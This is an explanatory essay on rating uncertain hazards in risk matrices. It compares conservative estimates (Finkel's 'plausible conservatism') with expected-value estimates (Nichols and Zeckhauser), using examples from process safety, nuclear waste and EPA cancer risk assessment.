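# Conservative and Best-Estimate Ratings of Uncertain Risks

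## Risk matrices and the kinds of estimate

A risk matrix is a table that ranks risks by category of likelihood on one axis and category of consequence on the other. Each cell has a risk level, and the organisation sets a required response for each level. To place a hazard in the table, an assessor has to estimate its likelihood and consequence, often without knowing either well. The assessor can use a central value, usually called a best estimate, or a conservative estimate, which is chosen because it is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. That choice can change which cell the hazard falls in, and therefore how much money and attention it gets.

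### How a team rates a scenario

Matrices differ in size and wording. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance for British military projects, each axis typically has between three and eight categories. Some organisations define them in words alone ("Remote"), others with numerical ranges, such as a frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. The ministry reproduces this example from an older British defence standard, in which class A is the most serious and the class settles how senior a manager must approve the risk:

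| | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable | Incredible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A | A | B | C | C |
| Critical | A | A | B | C | C | D |
| Marginal | A | B | C | C | D | D |
| Negligible | B | C | C | D | D | D |

The standard itself has likelihood down the side and consequence along the top. Swapping the two, as above, changes nothing in the method.

Safe Work Australia's *Guide for Major Hazard Facilities Safety Assessment* (2012) gives a worked example from process safety, the branch of engineering concerned with fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. The example company stores ammonia in three identical tanks. Its assessors first identify the event, a release from one of the tanks, and choose its consequence category on the basis that it could kill a number of people. They then look at incidents at similar facilities and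 judge such a release "not likely to occur", a category that the company's matrix equates with 1 in 10,000 a year. The five likelihood categories run from 1 in 10 a year down to 1 in 100,000, each a factor of ten from the next. The assessors read the risk level from the cell where the consequence and likelihood categories meet, and company rules set the required response to each level. For a "significant" risk, staff must document the scenario and explain its management to senior officers. For a "high" risk, they must check that they have found every possible control and put it in place where practicable, and management must approve any risk that stays as it is.

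A regulator can also set the response. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive and since withdrawn, divided risks at major chemical sites into three regions. An operator had to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a risk in the middle region, the operator had to show case by case that it was "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further measure would cost grossly more than it was worth. For a broadly acceptable risk, up-to-date good practice was enough.

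Much of this happens in long meetings. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a plant one process parameter at a time, asking what would happen if, for example, the pressure were too high. The consultants Nicholls and Carroll (2017), in *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach*, report that teams usually agree on the severity category quickly and then argue over frequency, which is further from anyone's experience. Serious scenarios often then get a layer of protection analysis, a more numerical study of frequency. In that analysis, each matrix cell can represent the number of independent safeguards the scenario needs, so an assessor who moves a scenario by one cell may add or remove a piece of equipment.

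The Ministry of Defence points out that when categories are a factor of ten wide on both axes, the risk at one corner of a cell is a hundred times the risk at the opposite corner. Some matrices use narrower categories. In NZTA's *Risk matrix*, a tool from New Zealand's transport agency, "possible" means once in 2 to 10 years and "unlikely" means once in 11 to 50, so each band is only about a factor of five wide. Both kinds of matrix are still coarse, which has drawn criticism. Small errors in an estimate often leave the rating unchanged, but the difference between a central and a high value is often not small.

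A single event can also end in several ways. A fire may hurt nobody or kill many people, and the Ministry of Defence lists as a weakness of the method the difficulty of choosing which pair of likelihood and consequence to enter. Both halves of the pair have to describe the same outcome. In one Safe Work Australia example, a warehouse stands beside a flammable-gas store, where an explosion has a frequency of 1 in 100 a year and would set the warehouse alight with probability 0.8, which makes 8 such fires per 1,000 years. The sprinklers fail to control one fire in ten, and the fire brigade is alerted only if staff are on site, so no alarm goes out in 76% of cases. An uncontrolled fire with no alarm, the outcome the owners fear most, therefore has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.76, or about 6 in 10,000 a year. A team that paired the damage from that fire with the frequency of all fires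 would overstate its likelihood thirteenfold, which is more than one category, and might never notice that its rating was conservative.

### What a single number can stand for

Suppose the team has settled on an outcome but the harm could vary in size. The mean, or expected value, is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. The median is the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. The mode, or most likely value, is the one with the highest probability. When the possible values are spread evenly around a centre, all three are the same, so it doesn't matter which one an assessor meant. Harms are seldom spread this way. They tend to have a long tail of rare, very large values, which raises the mean but barely changes the median or mode.

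The 90th and 95th percentiles are higher estimates, which the true quantity has a 10% and a 5% chance of exceeding, according to the assessor's own distribution. The worst credible consequence is the most severe outcome that assessors regard as realistic. It comes from judgement about scenarios and has no fixed percentile. A strict worst case sets everything to its most harmful value at once, whether or not that is realistic. In the Safe Work Australia guide, an operator of a liquefied-gas site modelled the explosion of its largest tank, heated by a sustained jet of flame from the tank next to it. It also modelled the explosion of an ordinary delivery tanker, which it thought more likely. Either event could go into a matrix under the heading "tank explosion".

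These values can lie far apart in real data. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) is a guide by the Safety Case Forum, a group of British nuclear operators, for people who write safety cases, the documents used to argue that a facility is safe. It gives the alpha radioactivity of 10,000 consignments of waste in gigabecquerels (GBq, billions of decays per second). The mean is 0.3 GBq, the 90th percentile is 2.0, the 99th is 3.4, and the most active consignment to date held 29, almost a hundred times the mean.

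The Forum does not give the median, but its figures limit how high it can be. One consignment in ten holds at least 2.0 GBq and one in a hundred at least 3.4 GBq, so the top tenth contributes at least 0.21 GBq to the average of 0.3 GBq, or about 70% of the total activity. The other nine tenths average less than 0.1 GBq each, so the median cannot be much above 0.2 GBq. An assessor who says that a typical consignment holds 0.3 GBq is already overstating the activity of most consignments.

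If harm rises in proportion to activity and the consequence categories are a factor of ten wide, the mean and the highest value are two categories apart. Such a gap can also determine whether British operators carry out design basis analysis, a formal demonstration that a plant's protections can cope with a fault. They do this analysis when the dose to a worker could pass a threshold such as 20 millisieverts (mSv). The Safety Case Forum describes a case in which a value below the maximum gives a dose of 19 mSv and the maximum gives 160 mSv. The maximum is not necessarily the right choice, because the next batch of measurements may include a higher value and the analysts would have to start again. The 90th percentile will probably stay above the mean even if the whole distribution shifts. Companies have used both the 90th and the 99th percentiles.

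### Two loose terms

The term "best estimate" is imprecise. The British nuclear regulator uses it in its definition of conservatism without explaining it, and the Safety Case Forum objects that it could mean the mean, the median or the mode. The choice matters most for the risks that are hardest to estimate. The Forum prefers the mean because, in a skewed distribution, the mean rises as the uncertainty grows, while the most likely value can be badly optimistic.

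The term "conservative" is even looser. The Forum calls an analysis conservative if its result should bound the best estimate on the safe side. For example, a worker's dose in some accident might be 15 mSv on a best estimate and 60 mSv on a conservative one. The definition doesn't specify how far on the safe side to go. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) has a much stricter definition in its glossary of toxicology, where a *conservative assessment of risk* assumes "the worst possible case scenario" and so gives the highest possible value. According to the entry, decisions based on this value will maximise safety. The Forum would call many such assessments over-conservative, and it holds that over-conservatism can make a site less safe. Two people who agree that a rating should be conservative can therefore have in mind numbers that differ by orders of magnitude.

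Labels can also mislead within a single organisation. One British nuclear operator routinely produced both worst-case and best-estimate figures for consequences, which differed by a factor of around 200 for doses from radioactive material taken into the body. The Safety Case Forum reports that reviewers found so many cautious assumptions in the "best estimate" that they judged it to be suitably conservative already.

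A rating may also be conservative on one axis and a best estimate on the other. The British regulator's principles for design basis analysis call for conservative estimates of consequences but best estimates of how often faults start, except for natural hazards such as earthquakes. A rating can also understate the risk. The Forum describes a safety-case author who learned that a facility had had two fires in ten years, argued that staff had since dealt with the causes, and entered a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Based on the record alone, the frequency would be 1 in 5 a year, 2,000 times higher.

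### Ignorance and real differences

The waste data are spread out because some consignments are far more radioactive than others. The Scientific Committee of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, calls such differences variability and uses "uncertainty" only for the state of the assessors' knowledge. Research can increase or reduce uncertainty, but it cannot remove variability, although people can often manage it. The Safety Case Forum classes the 10,000 consignments as "known uncertainty", which blurs this distinction, but its practical advice depends on it. Where operators know which containers make up the most active 1%, they can give those containers an extra safeguard and rate the remainder separately, instead of choosing one number for all of them.

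The same guide describes a store of old waste drums, which is a case of uncertainty proper. Each drum has definite contents that a sample would reveal, but moving the drums to sample them is itself risky. A monitor had recorded plutonium in every drum, though uranium is known to interfere with the monitor. When one drum leaked, the leak contained uranium and no plutonium. Inside the body, plutonium does roughly a million times as much harm as the same mass of uranium. The Forum thinks an assessor can justify assuming uranium for the drum that leaked, but it sees little alternative to assuming that the plutonium readings for the others are real.

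Most cases involve both variability and uncertainty, because a small sample from a varied population leaves the assessor unsure even of the population's mean. How to treat them depends on what is being rated. For instance, chemicals vary in how much more sensitive humans are to them than laboratory animals are. For a single untested chemical, EFSA's Scientific Committee treats that variability as part of the uncertainty, since nobody knows where in the range the chemical falls. For the combined risk from many chemicals, it keeps variability and uncertainty separate.

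Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on a probability distribution or a model, or cannot defend the one they have. Terms such as "mean" and "95th percentile" are then hard to apply, because they presuppose a distribution. People disagree about whether deep uncertainty is common. One view, which goes back to the economist Frank Knight, is that true uncertainty by definition cannot be quantified. The EFSA committee answers that probabilities can express a person's degree of belief, an option Knight recognised. It says experts can in principle give such a probability for any well-defined question on which they have some evidence. The committee concedes that they will sometimes be unable to, and that without evidence they can draw no scientific conclusion. It also leaves out unknown unknowns, which are possibilities nobody has thought of.

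### Caution, convenience and who decides

Assessors sometimes choose a high value to save effort, even when they know the true one. For example, the operator of a site with many sealed radioactive sources may know the exact strength of each but treat them all as equal to the strongest, to avoid writing separate analyses. The Safety Case Forum recommends this shortcut as long as it does not lead to needless precautions for the weaker sources. It also asks authors to label the shortcut, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether a high figure reflects missing knowledge or saved effort. Lowering the rating requires new evidence if the true value is unknown, but a brief review of existing records may be enough if assessors chose the high value for convenience.

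Even choosing a high value purely out of caution involves two judgements: how probable it is that a conservative assumption holds, and whether that probability is high enough. EFSA's Scientific Committee assigns the first to scientists and the second to risk managers, the officials who must weigh safety against cost and benefit. A matrix tends to merge the two. An engineer who enters a 95th percentile has accepted a 1 in 20 chance of understating the risk, but a manager who sees only the resulting cell does not know this. Experts may also rate risks too low. The Ministry of Defence warns that those who know where the boundaries of the matrix lie may shade their estimates downwards to attract less scrutiny from management. The ministry's guidance allows assessors to draw a risk with error bars instead of a single point. These show senior managers the uncertainty but do not settle which required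 response applies. Somebody still has to choose one value for that, which leaves open what the value should be and whether the assessor or the decision-maker should choose it.

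## The case for conservative estimates

The fullest argument for choosing a high value comes from a dispute among American scientists in the early 1990s. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, was reviewing how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the risks of toxic air pollutants. Where data were missing, the agency relied on defaults, which are standing assumptions about, for example, how people respond to a small dose of a chemical that has caused tumours in rodents at a large dose. The committee could not agree on how to choose defaults or when to drop them, so it printed two opposing appendices. Finkel (1994) wrote *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* on behalf of the members who wanted every default to be both cautious and scientifically plausible. Other members answered him in the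 National Research Council's *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*.

Finkel argues that a manager, unlike a scientist, cannot withhold judgement when evidence is lacking, because waiting for better data amounts to deciding that the present balance of risk and spending is right. Any number the manager uses may be wrong, so the manager has to choose which kind of error to favour. Finkel denies that favouring conservative estimates puts lives above money. A society could decide to spend a dollar or a billion dollars to save a life, and a conservative assessor would accept either decision. She would only prefer the error of spending more than the agreed amount to the error of leaving people unprotected.

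### Level and amount

A critic who calls an estimate too conservative may mean that the 95th percentile is more cautious than the problem warrants, which is a disagreement about values. Or the critic may mean that the assessor aimed for the 95th percentile but produced an estimate at the 99.9th, which is a mistake that Finkel does not defend. His argument covers only uncertainty. When people differ in how exposed or sensitive they are, whom to protect is a policy question that he leaves to others.

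He then distinguishes the level of conservatism from the amount, since the word "conservative" can refer to either. The level is how unlikely the assessor thinks it is that the true value exceeds the estimate, so a 99th percentile has a higher level than a 95th. The amount is the distance between the estimate and the central value. Physicists might report a best estimate of 186,300 miles per second for the speed of light and a 99th percentile of 186,301. The level of conservatism is high, but the amount is only one mile per second. For a poorly understood chemical, even the 75th percentile may be far above the central value.

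An agency can keep using the same percentile while the margin it adds to the best estimate shrinks. As research narrows the range of possible values, the 95th percentile generally moves towards the centre, and the agency can relax its controls without becoming any less careful. In a risk matrix, a hazard that assessors always rate at the 95th percentile would tend to move towards its best-estimate cell as evidence accumulated.

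### Missed dangers and wasted money

If an agency overestimates a risk, society spends more on reducing it than it would have if it had known the true risk. If the agency underestimates the risk, more people die than society would have tolerated. Finkel argues that the public and Congress mind the second error more, perhaps because deaths are irreversible or because people expect to regret a danger they could have prevented. He relies mostly on legal evidence, such as the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to consider substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to cause harm and has long required an "ample margin of safety". He also points to the habits of structural engineers and doctors, and to military planners, who ask how high the probability of an attack might reasonably be.

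Finkel's best-known example came from an industry coalition's attack on the EPA. The coalition had compared the agency's figures to inflated predictions of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport, outside Washington. Finkel replied that a traveller wants that kind of prediction, because arriving ten minutes early is much less bad than arriving ten minutes late. If an adviser does not know whether the airline will have a dozen ticket agents and no queue, or one agent and a twenty-minute queue, the traveller will allow twenty minutes as long as the long queue is plausible, rather than a best estimate somewhere between zero and twenty.

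The opposing members of the National Research Council committee thought the traveller would prefer a fuller description to any single number. They would tell her that the drive normally takes about 30 minutes, with a 20% chance that traffic adds between 10 and 30 minutes and a less than 5% chance that the trip takes more than an hour. This is better advice, but she still has to decide when to leave. If she allows an hour, she is acting on something like a 95th percentile, as Finkel would expect, but she has chosen it herself and knows the risk. Finkel also wants managers to see the distribution, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Someone rating a hazard in a matrix faces the same choice as the traveller, because the matrix takes one value on each axis.

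The analogy has a weakness that neither side mentions, because the traveller bears both the wait and the missed flight herself, whereas the people who pay for pollution controls are often not the people who breathe the air. How she treats her own time does not show how much a regulator should make others spend. Finkel also accepts that reasonable people may differ widely over how much worse one error is than the other, so his argument supports some upward adjustment, but an assessor cannot use it to choose between the 75th percentile and the 99th.

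Some critics would keep all such preferences out of the assessment and leave them to the manager. Finkel answers that no single number is neutral. The median, for example, treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, however large they are. Philosophers and statisticians still debate the issue. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, reports that many of them think assessors have a moral duty to weigh the consequences of error when they choose a model or a value. He objects that this argument treats risk assessment as if it were a null hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether to reject a claim.

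### Surprises

Finkel also expects that factors nobody has considered are more likely to raise a risk than to lower it. People may be exposed through unsuspected routes, or chemicals may do more harm together than separately. He admits that surprises could also show people to be more resistant than anyone thought.

Five years earlier, Finkel's *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* had given examples of factors that scientists knew about but assessors usually left out. A person may take in more of a contaminant by breathing the vapour in a hot shower than by drinking the water. Assessors also treated everyone as equally susceptible to carcinogens, although his preliminary study suggested that one person in twenty might be about 25 times more susceptible than the average. If an assessment omits such factors, a high value elsewhere in the calculation may bring the result closer to the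 truth. He conceded that this is an unsatisfying way to reach a right answer.

The record at the time seemed to contradict Finkel. According to Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, every re-evaluation proposed by then, including those of arsenic, dioxin and the solvent methylene chloride, had lowered the risk figure, generally by about a factor of ten. Finkel suspected that these cases were a biased sample, because regulators had little money to revisit old assessments and depended mainly on academic and industry researchers for new models and on companies for new data about particular chemicals.

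He also questioned how well supported some of the reductions were. For methylene chloride, the EPA had cut its potency estimate by a factor of 8.8, using a model with 46 biological parameters, each set at its best estimate. Two government scientists reran the model with a plausible range for every parameter and found a more than 5% chance that the potency estimate should have been raised. For vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen, the potency extrapolated from high doses was nine times lower than the potency derived from low-dose data.

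The closest thing to a general test was a comparison of 23 substances with both animal and human data. On average, the animal-based estimates were about right, though some were far too high and others far too low. The comparison had to leave out chemicals that cause tumours in rodents but have never been shown to harm people. Including them would have favoured the critics. None of this shows that surprises usually add risk. The argument is much stronger when an assessor can name what is missing, as with the shower, than when it rests on a general expectation.

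### Why the high end comes first

Three of Finkel's arguments do not depend on anyone's attitude to error. One concerns screening, the quick first assessment that sets aside risks too small to study further. A screening estimate that is too low can end the inquiry into a real danger, while one that is too high only leads to a second look. The whole committee accepted conservative estimates for screening.

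Finkel understood his opponents to want scientists to supply a central estimate and managers to add a safety margin. He objected that a manager cannot know what the margin should guard against without first seeing the high end of the range. Suppose a manager multiplies every central estimate by ten. For a well-studied hazard whose 95th percentile is twice the central estimate, the margin is five times larger than needed to cover that percentile. For a hazard whose 95th percentile is a hundred times the central estimate, the margin is ten times too small.

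Even a manager who wants only the mean needs to know the high values. An analyst who ignored the most active tenth of the British waste consignments would have badly misjudged their average. If a chemical's risk is either zero or some high value, depending on which of two theories is correct, the mean is that high value multiplied by the probability assigned to it. Finkel adds that when uncertainty is wide, the mean can be as high as the 90th or 95th percentile.

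These are good reasons to calculate a high estimate, but they do not show that a manager should act on it or that an assessor should enter it in a matrix. Finkel acknowledges that the committee disagreed about what to do with such estimates after producing them.

### The four-step procedure

In the first step of Finkel's proposal, which he calls "plausible conservatism", the agency asks knowledgeable scientists which of the competing models are plausible and adopts as its default the plausible model that tends to give the highest risk estimates. For cancer, the EPA's default was the linearized multistage model, in which risk at low doses is roughly proportional to dose and no dose is completely safe. Finkel would keep it because it had support in theory and data, no rival was clearly better, and it gave higher estimates than other plausible models. "Superlinear" models gave even higher estimates,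 but scientists considered them plausible only for certain chemicals, so they did not qualify as a general default.

In the second step, assessors work out how uncertain the model's parameters are and give the manager a distribution. The manager then openly picks a level of conservatism, such as the 95th percentile.

Finkel does not apply this treatment to the choice between models, because he thinks averaging incompatible theories produces nonsense. In 1987 the EPA proposed cutting its estimate of dioxin's potency by a factor of 17, partly because the new figure fell near the middle of the range between two models, one with a safe threshold and one without. Finkel objected that no chemical has half a threshold. He compared the average to treating a coin flip for a loaf of bread as half a loaf. His opponents on the National Research Council committee agreed that an assessor should not report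 only the average in such a case. They would tell the manager the probability that the risk is near zero and the probability that it is high.

The third step is to check the result and label it. For example, if epidemiologists have studied exposed people and found no excess cancers, their data set an upper limit on how potent the chemical can be. The agency should also tell readers that the estimate is deliberately high, without exaggerating or understating how high.

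The fourth step sets the test for abandoning a default. Finkel would require "persuasive evidence, as reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists", that the alternative is now at the conservative end of the plausible range. A model that predicts a lower risk can therefore replace the default only when scientists no longer find the default plausible, while one that predicts a higher risk can replace it once there is a consensus that the new model is plausible. Finkel acknowledges this asymmetry and expects the need for consensus to limit how often agencies adopt more alarming models.

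This last step divided the committee. The opposing members accepted cautious defaults but thought Finkel's test would exclude better science. They cited formaldehyde, for which the default gave an upper bound on cancer risk of 0.016 at a concentration of one part per million. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the relevant tissue in rats lowered the bound to 0.0028, and measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.00033, about a fiftieth of the original. If the standard for new evidence were too high, they argued, researchers would stop collecting it.

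Finkel thought the incentives instead favored starting with a high estimate. Researchers had put far more effort into models that lower estimates than into models that raise them, so an agency that starts high can expect others to test its assumptions, while one that starts low cannot count on anyone to look for a danger it missed. This argument is persuasive where companies have money at stake and can run the tests themselves. It does not solve the problem of delay, because the agency would keep using the old figure to regulate until a consensus formed.

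### Pitfalls and remedies

Finkel concedes that conservative estimates can make risks hard to compare and so distort priorities, because the same rule can be much more conservative in one case than in another. For instance, an assessor might assume that at every waste site the most exposed person encounters the pollution measured at the site boundary. This assumption is barely conservative if somebody lives at the boundary, but much more so if the nearest house is hundreds of yards away. Finkel imagines a regulator comparing two such estimates, one with a 1 in 10 chance of being too low and the other with a 1 in 1,000 chance, without knowing which is which.

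Finkel's main remedy is to state the level of conservatism and keep it roughly constant across assessments. This has to apply to the final result, because conservatism compounds when estimates are combined. If an assessor multiplies the 95th percentiles of three independent lognormal quantities with equal spread, the result is at about the 99.8th percentile of the product's distribution. Finkel would also calculate central estimates for ranking risks, though he warns that ranking two risks by their means may give the opposite order from ranking them by their upper bounds.

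The remedy would suit a matrix well, because if every rating came from the 95th percentile, managers would at least know how much caution each cell contained. However, Finkel's procedure cannot fully achieve this, because it assigns percentiles to parameters but chooses the model by judgement. It leaves out the probability that another model is correct, which he admits may be substantial. Two estimates can therefore both be labelled "95th percentile" even if nearly everyone accepts the model behind one and most experts doubt the model behind the other.

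Caution can also discourage research. If a regulator has said it will use only the animal test with the highest result, a company has almost no reason to pay for another test. Finkel called this a stacked deck and supported pooling comparable experiments. In 1994 he added that the EPA could accept good data into its existing models whether they raised or lowered the estimate. He thought it was still an open empirical question whether agencies systematically exaggerate risks, and he relied on the checks in his third step to catch the worst exaggerations.

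### When the calculation may be wrong

Finkel's procedure deals with doubts that assessors know they have. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered the possibility that the whole calculation is mistaken. They were researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, writing about catastrophes to which experts assign extremely low probabilities. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, that figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

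P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the expert's figure multiplied by the probability that the argument is sound. The second is the probability that the argument is flawed multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it is. Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

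The flaw rate is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Physicists have also made serious errors when the stakes were high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. An American particle collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed and repaired a significant gap in its safety argument.

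The correction raises the estimate, but the result is a corrected mean rather than a conservative estimate in Finkel's sense. The formula is an ordinary rule of probability that averages over the cases in which the argument is sound and unsound. It raises the figure only because the expert's figure was so close to zero. Ord and colleagues point out that the same correction would lower the probability if an expert had calculated that an event was almost certain.

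A conservative percentile could even miss the chance that the argument is flawed. In the worked example, the assessor is 99.9% sure that the argument is sound and the risk is therefore one in a billion. Her 95th and even her 99th percentile would still be one in a billion, while her mean would be a thousand times higher. Ord and colleagues likewise conclude that it is "not enough to make conservative estimates" by choosing extreme values within a model. They recommend independent arguments for the same conclusion, so that if one fails another may still hold, and a separate team whose job is to show that the risk is real.

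For most hazards in an industrial matrix, the correction is small if the analysis is good. With the same two probabilities of 1 in 1,000, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year rises by only about 10%. The correction is larger when the analysis is weak. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the team has missed something important, and the true frequency would then be 1 in 100 a year, the corrected figure is about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is two categories higher in a matrix whose bands are a factor of ten wide.

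The result depends heavily on the probability of harm if the argument is flawed, which is also the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought few people would claim to know that probability. An assessor who enters her best guess for it gets a corrected mean, but deliberately entering a high value makes the estimate conservative.

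## The case for expected values

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) argued that assessors should report the mean of the possible risks, and that officials who want extra protection should adopt stricter policies rather than ask for higher estimates.

Nichols and Zeckhauser mainly criticized how the EPA assessed cancer risks. The officials who decided on regulations usually saw only a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk almost certainly does not exceed. They rarely learned the most likely value or the range, although the agency's own assessors admitted that in most cases the risk could be zero. Many of the choices behind the upper bound looked purely technical, such as whether to convert a mouse's dose into an equivalent human dose by body weight or by surface area. The EPA used surface area, which gives a risk about 13 times higher, although studies of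 chemicals tested in several species gave little reason to prefer either method. It also counted benign tumours in test animals along with malignant ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser compared this to performing an autopsy on everyone who dies and blaming cancer whenever the pathologist finds a tumour of any kind.

Critics of the EPA often asked assessors to report a range instead. Nichols and Zeckhauser supported this but thought it was not enough. An official who knows only that the risk lies between two distant values has to guess which is nearer the truth, and that is a scientific question. They therefore wanted scientists to state how probable each estimate is, and officials to base most decisions about health risks on the mean.

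### The weighted average

Suppose one set of assumptions puts the cancer risk from a chemical at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Scientists think there is a 90% chance that the lower figure is correct and a 10% chance that the higher one is. The mean is:

0.9 × (1 in 100,000) + 0.1 × (1 in 10,000) = 1.9 in 100,000

The expected value is almost twice the most likely value and about a fifth of the high one. It accounts for both the 9 in 10 chance that the risk is at the most likely value and the 1 in 10 chance that it is ten times greater. An official who used only one of those values would ignore the chance that the other is correct.

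The mean accounts for the bad case, since more than half of the 1.9 comes from the estimate that scientists think is probably wrong. It also falls as evidence against the bad case grows. If new research cut the probability of the higher figure from 10% to 1%, the mean would fall to about 1.1 in 100,000, but the upper bound would stay at 1 in 10,000 for as long as assessors considered that figure plausible.

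Nichols and Zeckhauser thought expected values would make risks easier to compare, because one estimate would exceed another only when scientists believed the risk was greater, not because assessors had exaggerated it more. They also worried that officials would stop trusting assessors who "always cry wolf". An official who knows that the figures are inflated, but not by how much, may guess at a discount and rely more on what industry can afford or on short-term political pressure.

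### Two chemicals

Their second example is a choice between two chemicals. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The annual probability of getting cancer from B is therefore 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the probability for A. A cautious person might still choose A, and so double their risk, because B's upper bound is ten times higher than A's risk.

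Some defenders of upper bounds replied that most people are risk averse and that estimates should reflect this. Nichols and Zeckhauser answered that risk aversion concerns how people value outcomes, not how probable they think the outcomes are. A homeowner might pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although her expected loss is only $100. She can judge the chance of fire correctly and still pay the extra $100, because she would much rather lose $200 for certain than risk losing the house.

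With both chemicals, the person either gets cancer or does not, so risk aversion gives no reason to prefer A. Only the total probability of cancer matters, whether it comes from a known risk or from a small chance of a larger one.

They treated the fear of cancer in the same way. If people think dying of cancer is worse than dying of heart disease, officials can give each cancer death more weight when they compare costs and benefits. A school that cares most about its weakest pupils should likewise give their progress more weight, but it has no reason to overestimate how well a reading programme works for them.

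### Many deaths at once

The argument is harder to apply to a whole population. Suppose A and B are pesticides and a million people will be exposed to whichever one the EPA allows. A would cause about 100 cancers a year. B has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 a year and a 95% chance of causing none, for a mean of 50. (Nichols and Zeckhauser give 10 and 100 cancers, a tenth of what their own risk figures imply for a million people, but this doesn't change the comparison.) Each person would still be safer with B, but society might worry more about the small chance of 1,000 cases.

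Some people have proposed that the loss from an accident rises with the square of the number killed. By this rule, an accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as a million separate deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser were "extremely skeptical". They accepted that large accidents attract more attention but doubted that the total loss is greater. Even if it is, they argued, that is no reason to inflate the risk estimate.

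Parts of their case depend on rejecting the square rule, as the pesticides show. If every cancer is fatal and each year's deaths count as a single incident, A has a loss of 100², or 10,000. B has a 5% chance of a loss of 1,000², which gives an expected loss of 50,000. B is therefore five times as bad as A under the square rule, but half as bad by expected deaths. The order reverses for any power above about 1.3, so the preference for B holds for a population only if many deaths in one incident are not much worse than the same number in separate incidents.

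Their objection to inflated estimates still holds, however. If an assessor used B's upper bound in the same calculation, B would look a hundred times worse than A instead of five times. If the chance that B is dangerous were only 0.5%, its expected loss under the square rule would be 5,000, half that of A, but an official relying on upper bounds would still reject B. Someone who especially dreads catastrophes should give large accidents more weight but keep the probabilities accurate.

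But she needs more than the mean number of deaths. A mean of 50 could describe 50 deaths every year or a 5% chance each year of 1,000 deaths, and under the square rule the second is twenty times worse. A risk matrix preserves some of this information because it records likelihood and consequence separately. An organisation that dreads large accidents can assign a stricter response to the most severe consequence category, and its assessors can still enter their honest estimates.

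Nichols and Zeckhauser thought attitudes to catastrophe were largely irrelevant to pollutants that cause cancer. Even on conservative assumptions, an EPA study attributed fewer than 2,000 of the 850,000 cancers a year in the United States to several dozen airborne substances, and these cases were too scattered to distinguish from ordinary variation. Their point is fair for pollutants, but it does not cover the explosions and toxic releases that industrial plants put in their risk matrices, which can kill many people at once.

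### The mean or the whole distribution

The members of the National Research Council committee who opposed Finkel in 1994 accepted that, in theory, the mean is the best single number for making decisions, but, as with the drive to the airport, they preferred to give the full distribution. They worried, among other things, that readers could easily mistake a mean for an upper bound, because the EPA's figures had generally been upper bounds for more than a decade. Nichols and Zeckhauser would also have reported the probabilities, but for a risk like that of chemical B they would have wanted the official to act on the average of 1 in 20,000.

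The opposing members did not expect this much analysis for every chemical. They thought a written summary might be enough for chemicals with the least data. For a chemical with several animal studies, assessors might report an upper bound based on the most sensitive animals. Only the largest bodies of data would support a full distribution, which assessors could summarise with a mean and upper and lower limits. The members knew of no major regulatory decision based on such an analysis, and Nichols and Zeckhauser had described their approach as a long-range goal. Nobody could objectively judge the probabilities at steps such as extrapolating from animals to humans, so assessors would have to ask several experts for subjective estimates.

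The members also objected that a single conservative number gives assessors too much power. If officials see only that number, whoever chooses the assumptions behind it in effect sets the policy. The members thought officials can and should override a cautious default when they believe public policy requires it, as long as they explain their reasons and do not present the decision as science.

### Means, medians and modes

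Finkel agreed that someone who minds overestimates and underestimates equally should use the mean. But he objected that the "central" estimates his opponents favoured were usually medians or modes, and so tended to fall below the mean. He called them "anti-conservative". If an assessor's median is X and the standard error is a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is about 14X. An assessor who reports X as the best estimate then understates the mean by more than one category in a matrix whose bands are a factor of ten wide.

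Finkel's point that no single number is neutral applies to the mode and the mean as well as the median. The mode has the best chance of being right, but choosing it gives no weight to how wrong the estimate could be. The mean balances overestimates against underestimates, counting each error as its probability multiplied by its size, and choosing to balance them this way is also a value judgement.

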